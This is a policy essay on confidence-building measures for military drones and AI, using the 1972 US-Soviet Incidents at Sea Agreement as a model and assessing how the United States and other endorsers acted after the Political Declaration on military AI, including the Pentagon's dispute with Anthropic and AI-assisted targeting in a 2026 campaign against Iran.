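A government could promise that its drones will behave in certain ways near other countries' forces, whose crews would see whether they did. The American and Soviet navies exchanged such promises about their ships and aircraft in 1972, and mostly kept them through some tense years of the Cold War. By contrast, a rival would still have to guess who approves each strike, even after reading a candid annual report.

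### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft made threatening passes over them. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, recounts two of the worst cases. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making repeated close passes of another carrier, and its whole crew died.

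Washington had proposed talks two months before the crash, but Moscow did not accept until late 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they discussed practical matters and avoided political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the text on 25 May 1972 at the Moscow summit, where nuclear arms agreements overshadowed it, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes.

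The agreement was legally binding, unlike the Political Declaration, but its duties were modest:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and do not get in the way of formations, or of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Ships watching the other side keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship or shines a light on its bridge.
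- Pilots approach with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships.
- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The term "well clear" specified no distance, so it sounds as vague as "appropriate" testing in the Political Declaration. But two captains who disagree about whether their ships stayed "well clear" have both seen how close the ships came.

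The navies sent complaints through the naval attaché in the other capital, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, and delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) takes its title from Weinel's false claim to Admiral Alekseyev that the Soviet delegation's luggage was missing because the Americans had not finished searching it. The luggage had missed its flight, but Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The meeting also produced a protocol that banned simulated attacks on merchant ships.

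The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of six violations in a week around the landing ship USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The navy's top officer considered postponing the May review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that a legal adviser argued successfully against postponement because the review was where the Americans could seek redress. The US delegation went to Moscow, declined the more extravagant entertainment and discussed the incidents.

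Complaints sometimes changed behaviour on both sides. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets had dropped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review, and that the Americans had changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels working to recover the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped.

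Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the signing. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. These figures come from American sources, and détente, the general easing of relations in those years, may have contributed to the early fall. But Lehman said in 1985, when relations had been poor for some time, that incidents were still far below the level of the 1960s. The agreement therefore probably accounts for much of the decline.

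It also failed at times, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships off Crimea in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. Still, other governments adopted the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed such an agreement with Moscow. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement covering their armed forces in general, which the United Nations published as *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990).

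### Why the navies needed no inspectors

Almost everything the agreement prohibited would happen close to the other side's ship or aircraft. If a ship lit up another's bridge, the captain would know without an inspector, and his crew could take photographs. The trade-off between transparency and security hardly arose, because a rival was almost certain to detect a breach without either navy revealing anything about its weapons. The victim could also respond easily, by protesting or by treating the other side's ships the same way.

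The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) gives some of the credit for the agreement's success to the naval officers who managed it. Unlike career diplomats, they knew what a dangerous turn looked like from a ship's bridge.

Visible rules can still fail. The United States and China agreed on consultations about safety at sea in 1998 and on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, yet incidents have continued. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who opposed copying the Soviet agreement, gives two reasons that still seem relevant. First, the two countries disagree about whether foreign forces may carry out surveillance within 200 nautical miles of a coast, so each can blame the other even when they agree on what happened. Second, much of the harassment came from vessels outside the navy. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered, stopped in front of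 the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, forcing it to make an emergency stop. An agreement on drones should therefore cover every uncrewed craft that a government controls, whichever agency or company operates it.

Border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but both armies generally kept to the rule against using firearms, which probably saved lives. Soldiers can tell at once whether the other side has broken that rule.

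### Proposals for drones and autonomous craft

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it, and then struck and destroyed it. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. He calls for new rules of the road that include uncrewed craft.

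Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would rely on rivals being able to see a drone's behaviour, though not its code. Few people seem to have developed the idea before then. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a later workshop, held after CNAS received a $100,000 grant to study whether such an agreement was feasible. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

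The table lists the main proposals. The estimates of who would notice a breach, and how fast, assume that both sides have ordinary radar and cameras.

| Measure | What a government promises | Who would notice a breach | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters | Its drones keep their distance and do not simulate attacks | The crew of the other ship or aircraft | Seconds or minutes |
| Shooting second | Its drones fire only if someone fires at them | The target, though the two sides may dispute who fired first | At once |
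| Marking | Lights, flags or radio signals show when software is in control | Anyone nearby if the mark is missing; hardly anyone if it is false | At once, or perhaps never |
| Closed areas | It sends no autonomous craft into a listed zone | Coastal radar, patrols and satellites | Minutes to days |
| Notice of tests and deployments | It announces the time and place beforehand | Ships and aircraft nearby | When the activity starts; never for a test indoors |
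| Hotline | An officer with authority answers | The caller | Minutes |
| Accident reports | It explains each accident by a deadline | The other party, if its forces were involved | On the day the report is due |

Horowitz and Scharre hope for rules that enforce themselves because breaking them would hurt the state that did so. If an army fakes surrenders, for example, its enemy will soon stop accepting real ones. They also draw a warning from the First World War. Prize law had for centuries regulated how ships could attack and capture others at sea, but submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and governments soon abandoned the restraint. They would probably also abandon a distance rule that made naval drones useless for surveillance.

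A government could announce a shoot-second policy on its own. If every government did the same and their drones worked properly, no drone would fire first. But software can mistake a flare or a collision for an attack, in which case each side's drones might register the other side as having fired first.

Markings that show software is controlling a craft are harder to trust. When a pilot tips an aircraft's wing to show the missiles underneath, the other pilot can see the missiles themselves. A light that means "software is steering" is only a claim, because the owner can switch it on or off. Even an accurate light could mislead an observer, since a boat may navigate by itself but need a person's approval to fire.

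Horowitz and Scharre suggest closing demilitarised zones, airliners' routes and waters that several states claim to autonomous craft. They recognise that governments will resist where closure matters most, because staying out of disputed waters could look like giving up a claim. They think agreement is more likely where the parties already accept that a dispute exists and have ways to keep their forces apart. A ban on all uncrewed craft would be easier to enforce than one on autonomous craft alone, since radar operators can't tell whether a boat is choosing its own course.

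Notice of tests has good precedents besides the one in the 1972 agreement. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states to announce missile launches have proved durable. A hotline needs more upkeep. Officials should already be used to talking when a crisis comes, as the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) suggests. The annual naval reviews gave the Americans and Soviets that practice.

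Accident reports would help engineers avoid repeating one another's mistakes, but an enemy would also learn from them what confuses the software. Governments might accept a duty to report only accidents that affected the other side, which already knows that something went wrong. Kahn argues in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023) that such accidents are inevitable and that states need a framework ready beforehand, with ways to step back from a conflict neither side wants.

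### A drone boat fires near a frigate

In a hypothetical encounter, a frigate is watching a rival's naval exercise in disputed waters. An armed, uncrewed boat speeds towards the frigate, turns across its bow at 150 metres and fires a short burst into the sea, hurting nobody.

Suppose first that the two countries have no rules for such encounters. The rival's boats often come close, so the captain has no clear point at which to raise the alarm. After the burst, he cannot tell whether an officer fired, a commander had set the software to warn ships away, or the software had made a mistake. He trains his guns on the boat. If the burst was an accident, the boat's operators may have been as surprised as he was and may now think the frigate is about to attack.

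The next day, the boat's owner says it malfunctioned. In this example, with invented figures, the frigate's government at first saw a 50% chance that the burst was an accident. It thinks 90% of governments would give this explanation after a real accident, and 70% after ordering the burst, so the explanation raises its estimate only to 56%. Its navy may decide to sink the next boat that comes near. The owner, which may know the burst was an accident, would probably see the sinking as unprovoked.

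Suppose the two countries have agreed on three rules. Armed drone boats must stay at least two nautical miles from the other side's warships. After an incident, an officer must answer the hotline within 15 minutes. The country that owns the boat must then keep all its boats of that type in port until it has explained what happened.

At 30 knots, the boat crosses the two-mile line almost four minutes before it fires. The captain can sound a warning, turn away and ask his headquarters to call. When he trains his guns on the boat, its operators know he is reacting to a breach, so they have less reason to fear an unprovoked attack.

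The owner answers the call and orders its boats into port, where satellites can see them. A government that had a real accident can do this without giving up much, whereas one that is using the boats to harass foreign ships would have to stop. If 60% of governments would comply after an accident but only 15% after ordering the burst, a recall has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a rival's belief in an accident from 50% to 80%. If the boats stay at sea, that belief falls to 32%. A government could recall its boats without any agreement, but nobody would then expect it to, so a rival could infer much less if it didn't.

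If the boat had hit the frigate instead, each side might blame the other's steering. The ordinary international rules on collisions would help settle which vessel should have given way, and both sides' radar records would show their courses. The frigate's government would still not know whether software had been steering the boat, but it would only need to know that the owner's boat had broken the rule.

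### Objections to rules of conduct

Blaming a malfunction becomes less convincing each time a state does it, which weakens the objection that a state could harass its rival and use this excuse every time. If, within a few months of the first burst, a real fault would cause a second in 10% of cases and a government that had ordered the first would order another in 60%, a second burst would reduce the belief in an accident from 80% to 40%. The rules could also make the owner responsible for a breach whatever its cause. Lawfare makes the related point that lying is easier when no agreed rules define the offence.

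Marking might also invite attacks. In September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have hit an American drone vessel at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, and Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) notes that the Guard identified the vessel by hull number. This suggests that attackers can already recognise such vessels, though it does not show that the number attracted the attack. A light showing that software was in control would be more useful to attackers, because they might know how to trick the software. Navies could reasonably use such signals in peacetime and switch them off in war. They could also leave out marking, since a distance rule works the same way whether a person or software is steering.

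Speed is a bigger problem, because two drones could finish a fight before anyone used a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that operators may be unable to recall a craft that has lost its communication link. A hotline would still be useful in the hours after the fight, when ministers decide whether to retaliate. Distance rules and closed areas help before a fight by keeping drones apart. Governments could also require any craft that loses its link to head home, and a rival could see whether it did.

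Drones may also meet with no human witness nearby. Sutton (2026) reports in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* that a Ukrainian naval drone sank a Russian one in September, in the first fight of its kind. The 1972 agreement relied on sailors who saw what happened and could describe it at the next review. After a fight between drones, each government may have only its own video, which it could edit, or nothing if the link failed. Altmann's hash scheme could help if each side sent its code to a trusted third party straight after the incident.

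### What these rules leave untouched

A drone boat that stays two miles from every foreign warship complies with a distance rule whether an officer or software is steering it. Years of compliance would therefore be weak evidence of human control, because a navy with reliable software could comply just as well. The rule would also lapse if war began, and the same boat might then pick and sink its own targets. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced in November that Trump and Xi wanted a human involved in major military operations, but a rival frigate captain could not check whether one was. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

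Some promises that rivals can see being kept could even reduce human control. If a boat automatically fires back whenever someone shoots at it, its owner has kept a promise not to shoot first, but nobody has judged whether to fire that particular shot.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

No government appears to have adopted an incidents agreement specifically for autonomous craft, though some states want a UN working group to focus on confidence-building measures. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued in 2020 for such measures between the US and China, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

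The closest thing under negotiation is a military memorandum between Washington and Beijing. After the September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to sign one on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and to do so "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November. They discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), and how to avoid miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither account mentions drones.

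In mid-November, divisions within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a South China Morning Post story that Церковный (2026) summarised in a Russian magazine article, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. Neither government seems to have announced a signing by early December.

Encounters are becoming more likely. In October the US Navy deployed a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel for the first time (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Washington and Beijing could start quickly by stating that their 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air also apply to uncrewed craft. They would not have to agree on what counts as autonomous, and the captains who already report dangerous manoeuvres could report those by drones too.

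## What governments did after endorsing

If endorsers treat military AI more carefully than other governments do, a rival can use the list of endorsers to judge which governments are likely to be careful, even if endorsing changed nobody's behaviour. If endorsing also made them more careful, that alone is reason to promote declarations. The United States is the natural first case because it wrote the Political Declaration and then changed its policy sharply in 2025 and 2026.

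### The American reversal

The Trump administration stopped the Declaration's meetings in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI at the UN that October, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Palayer and Bruun record the same switch on Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to six.

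The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that Washington would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The resolution on military AI only arranged three days of informal talks, so the objection must have been to where such talks might lead. The explanation also called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI, on the grounds that its armed forces were the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) makes much the same claim. Neither text mentions the Political Declaration, although it would have been an obvious thing to cite.

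The diplomats added that they welcomed discussion outside the UN. But the Declaration's working groups were outside the UN, as are the REAIM summits. Horowitz and Kahn write that the United States sent a much smaller delegation to A Coruña than to Seoul, and it then declined to endorse the text. Dislike of the UN can explain why no Americans came to the Geneva exchanges in June 2026, but not these other decisions.

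US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, the newest commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. By early July, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use", which ruled out stricter limits set by suppliers. In June, Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI even faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

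Hegseth also called for an end to "blockers" in a list that includes testing and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing rules themselves as an obstacle, though the sentence is badly written and could mean that he wants to remove obstacles to testing.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further in stating that the memo "apparently removed" a requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment. This seems to be a mistake, because the memo does not mention human judgment and the requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which stayed in force. Still, Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the memo. His board might also be able to waive the directive's senior reviews, since they are largely department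 policy.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post account of the last 15 hours. American and Russian diplomats reportedly deleted requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner and that a person review AI-selected targets before an attack. Each country brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

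The Post's sources were anonymous and the State Department did not respond, so the account may be one-sided, but other reporting broadly supports it. Le Poidevin wrote for Reuters on the eve of the agreement that the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington had formally asked at least six governments for support. One diplomat took this as a sign that the Americans wanted a deal. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* adds that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment in particular.

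The adopted text is stronger than this suggests. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The United States denied in 2025 that existing law requires them. If the summary is accurate, the United States did not block a principle it had recently disputed, but removed the detail that would have made it easier to apply.

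The final text drops references to reliability and traceability, two of the Pentagon's five principles for AI. Perhaps Washington accepts these standards but does not want other governments to hold it to them. Or it may have been preparing to loosen Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon was then revising. A rival could not tell from the deletions which explanation was correct.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused even to accept the word "negotiate" at the review conference in November. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

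### Whether Washington broke its promise

The United States has stopped promoting the Political Declaration but does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that Washington had "suspended" its efforts, and did not report a withdrawal. Endorsements do not expire, and the Declaration has no procedure for leaving.

Much of what it has done since 2025 does not contradict that text.

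| What Washington did | Does it conflict with the Political Declaration? |
|---|---|
| Stopped the plenary and working groups in 2025 | Fairly clearly, because endorsers promised to continue discussions among themselves |
| Voted against two UN resolutions in 2025 | No, because endorsers did not promise to support UN talks |
| Told officials to remove "blockers" to fielding AI in January 2026 | Only if weapons then received less than "appropriate and rigorous" testing |
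| Declined to endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026 | No |
| Stayed away from the Geneva exchanges in June 2026 | No |
| Reportedly helped to delete human-review wording in September 2026 | No, because the Declaration does not require such a review |

The clearest departure is that the meetings stopped, which anyone could see. A rival would care much more about the promises on testing and training, but nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it still keeps them.

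The administration's view of arms control may help explain its neglect of the Declaration. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements. He was not discussing AI, but the Declaration is neither verifiable nor enforceable. The November understanding with Xi on military AI isn't either, so the administration does not always apply this standard.

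### The dispute with Anthropic

Outsiders learned more about American intentions from a contract dispute in early 2026 than from the Declaration. Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with its Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Its usage policy prohibits customers from using the models to incite violence or design weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, American forces used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and inquiries about this caused concern inside the Pentagon.

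Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a security concern.

The Pentagon can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. But neither American law nor the Pentagon's directive bans autonomous weapons, so an "any lawful use" clause permits the use that Anthropic had refused, provided the weapon complies with the law of armed conflict.

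A foreign reader could learn from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that Washington wanted to keep the option of using commercial AI in autonomous weapons, and was prepared to lose a major supplier over the principle. The dispute did not show that the Pentagon was building such a weapon. It became public because Anthropic had its own reasons to explain its refusal.

The order to stop using Anthropic's products was also slow to take effect. According to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for planning and targeting support just hours after the order. The staff may have had no replacement ready. Even so, if an instruction from the president can take time to change what a headquarters does, a non-binding text negotiated by diplomats probably has less effect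 there.

### Human review in the Iran war

Central Command was then beginning Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that started on 28 February. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*.

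DefenseScoop reported that the command's head, Admiral Cooper, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. That can be true only of staff planning with Maven, because Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets.

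A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone does not show that the review was careless. If each target needed ten minutes of one person's attention, seven desks staffed around the clock would be enough, and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets well in advance. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets and how long they took, and Central Command has good military reasons to keep both figures secret.

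On the first day of the campaign a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary findings were that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base but had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Whoever approved the strike may therefore have relied on ten-year-old information.

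Defense One infers that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could check it, which is plausible but not established. Old records can also lead staff to attack the wrong building without any help from AI, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an error that Washington blamed on outdated maps. If Cooper's description is right, Minab does show that a final human decision was not enough to catch the mistake. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that approval may not amount to control when AI leaves people so little time to intervene.

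The value of the approval also depends on how well the software works. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021 an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. AI has improved enormously since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how Maven performs in 2026. The Declaration's measures on testing and automation bias are still sensible, because an operator who believed the 90% figure would have had little reason to check the system's output.

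None of this proves that the United States broke the Declaration. Its forces could have trained every analyst and tested Maven thoroughly and still have bombed the school, because endorsing states promise only appropriate care.

### Ukraine, Russia and Israel

Ukraine has endorsed both the Political Declaration and the A Coruña text. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one company representative said this was to protect civilians. Russia has endorsed neither text. In July 2026, an autonomous drone reportedly killed three civilians in a Russian attack.

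This is what we would expect if endorsement were a good guide to conduct, but the evidence is thin. It consists of a single incident on one side and, on the other, statements by manufacturers, who want foreign customers and support and may not know how every unit uses their drones. Ukraine also has reasons for caution unrelated to declarations. It is fighting over its own towns, so the civilians a faulty drone hits are often Ukrainian.

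Israel fits the pattern less well. It endorsed the Political Declaration, but it voted against both UN resolutions in 2025 and is not among the A Coruña endorsers listed by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Yu notes that its forces rely heavily on AI in Gaza. Israel and the United States, both endorsers of the Declaration, are among the heaviest known users of AI in targeting. This is consistent with the Declaration, which does not call for states to use military AI sparingly, so a rival should not take an endorsement as a sign that a state will do so.

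### Changes by other endorsers

A government would provide direct evidence of influence by naming a policy, review or training course it had introduced because of one of the texts. Some governments did make relevant changes after endorsing, but the best-documented changes originated in earlier work.

France set up a defence AI agency in 2024, the year after the first REAIM summit and the Declaration, but the agency formalised a strategy from 2019, according to a student study for UNIDIR by Grantland and colleagues. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI likewise followed its 2022 policy. Both governments could well have taken these steps without any declaration. American policy also predated the Declaration, which Vergun presented in 2023 as building on more than a decade of that policy. The Pentagon finished updating its own directive a month before the first draft of the Declaration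 appeared.

*Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's summary of states' views, lists the Declaration and REAIM among existing initiatives. Palayer and Bruun count submissions from 31 member states. A favourable mention in a submission shows that diplomats value a text, but not that their armed forces have changed anything because of it.

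Public acknowledgement may also be a poor measure of a declaration's influence. A defence ministry that rewrites its training course after a conversation at the Maryland plenary has little reason to say where the idea came from, and some reason to present it as its own. The endorsers most likely to have learned something are smaller states without an earlier policy, whose documents foreign researchers are least likely to read.

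Legislators can also write similar rules without any declaration. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) links the provision to the spread of military AI and autonomous weapons. If Congress passes it, a researcher who looked only at dates might credit it to the Political Declaration.

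### Why good behaviour proves little

In the early 1990s, some researchers who study treaties argued that states keep most of their agreements, and break them mainly because the rules are unclear or they lack the capacity to comply. If so, negotiators should focus less on punishment and more on clear rules and practical help.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They pointed out that governments choose which agreements to make, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Compliance will then be high even if the agreement has no effect. They proposed judging an agreement by its "depth", meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they tend to need stronger enforcement. A good record on shallow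 agreements therefore does not show that states would comply with demanding ones without enforcement.

The Political Declaration seems to require little change from the United States, which wrote it and already had a stricter written policy on autonomous weapons. It may require more of a country that had no AI policy. The older view that states break commitments because they lack capacity is also more convincing for such a country, since a ministry that fails to test its software properly may be short of engineers rather than dishonest.

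Comparing endorsers with other states can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 100 governments, 40 are careful with military AI and 60 are not. A declaration is endorsed by 36 of the careful governments and 24 of the careless ones. Five years later, a researcher counts again.

| | Careful among the 60 endorsers | Careful among the 40 others |
|---|---|---|
| When they endorsed | 36 (60%) | 4 (10%) |
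| Five years later, if endorsing made no difference | 42 (70%) | 8 (20%) |
| Five years later, if endorsing helped | 48 (80%) | 8 (20%) |

Endorsers are six times as likely as non-endorsers to be careful at the start, before the declaration has had time to have any effect. A rival can still use the list of endorsers to guess which governments are careful, but a campaigner would be wrong to cite the 60% as an achievement of the declaration.

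The change among endorsers is also misleading on its own. In the middle row, endorsers improve by ten percentage points, but so does everyone else, perhaps because better testing tools have become available. Endorsers improve more than the others only in the last row, where the extra ten points are the estimated effect of endorsing.

### Comparisons that could show an effect

Even that estimate assumes that endorsers would otherwise have improved at the same rate as other governments, which may not be true. A government about to reform its testing has a good reason to endorse a text on testing, and it would improve faster whatever the text contained.

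A better comparison would be between similar governments that did or did not endorse for reasons unrelated to their practice. The A Coruña summit may have provided one by accident. Finland and Romania endorsed, while Poland and the Baltic states did not, though all of them belong to NATO and the EU and have strong reasons to worry about Russia. If Poland and the Baltic states stayed out because of transatlantic tension, the split is little evidence of how carefully each government already handled AI.

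A researcher could track whether these governments adopt suggestions specific to the A Coruña text, such as naming an official responsible for AI or reviewing incidents. If Finland and Romania adopted them by 2029 and the others did not, the researcher could give the text some of the credit. However, the sample is very small, and NATO may persuade all of these governments to adopt the same practices.

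A change in the Political Declaration's wording offers another way to test its influence. Between February and November 2023, the United States added automation bias to the measure on training. If endorsers' training courses began to cover the subject soon afterwards, and did so more often than courses in comparable countries that had not endorsed, that would suggest some influence. An internal document, such as a test plan or budget request, that cited the Declaration as a reason for extra trials would be stronger evidence, because it would directly link the Declaration to a specific decision.

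Nearly all of these comparisons depend on information about practice that ministries do not currently publish in a comparable form. That information would also have to cover governments that did not endorse, which have even less reason to supply it.

### Two readings of the American case

The American reversal can be read as a sign that the promise was empty. The United States wrote the Declaration, persuaded more than 50 governments to join, and abandoned the meetings within two years of the final text. It did not have to explain itself, and no other endorser seems to have penalized it. If the country that wrote the Declaration can drop it so easily, rivals have little reason to rely on any other country's endorsement.

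The reversal mostly concerned diplomacy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, including its human-judgment rule, was still in force in early December 2026, and Central Command was still saying publicly that humans decide. The Pentagon may still be following most of the Declaration's ten measures, as it did before it wrote them down for other countries. If so, its good conduct never depended on the Declaration, which gives the Declaration's supporters little reassurance.

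On the opposite reading, the visible abandonment was itself useful. Foreign governments could watch the working groups, and when the meetings stopped in 2025, they had an early sign that American policy was changing. The votes at the UN and the refusal at A Coruña confirmed it. Without the earlier promises, a "no" vote or an absence would have been much harder to interpret.

How much a rival could learn from the end of the meetings depends on why Washington stopped them. In an invented example, a rival is 60% confident that the Pentagon tests its weapons carefully. If the rival thought that 30% of careless governments would stop the meetings but only 10% of careful ones, its confidence would fall to 33%. But Just Security describes an administration with no interest in building international norms, which would probably have stopped the meetings whether or not the Pentagon tested carefully.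 If the rival instead thought that 90% of careless governments and 80% of careful ones would stop them, its confidence would fall only to 57%.

The abandonment was therefore good evidence about American diplomacy but revealed little about American weapons. A foreign analyst would have learned more about the weapons from Hegseth's memo and the quarrel with Anthropic, neither of which had anything to do with confidence-building. This unwelcome news could help a rival avoid misjudging Washington, but it is very unlikely to have made the rival less afraid.

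The Trump administration's silence about the US endorsement made the signal to other governments weaker than it could have been. A formal withdrawal would have been unambiguous, and a formal reaffirmation would have reassured some governments that only the meetings had ended. If endorsements lapsed unless governments renewed them each year, the administration would have had to choose between renewing the US endorsement and letting it lapse.
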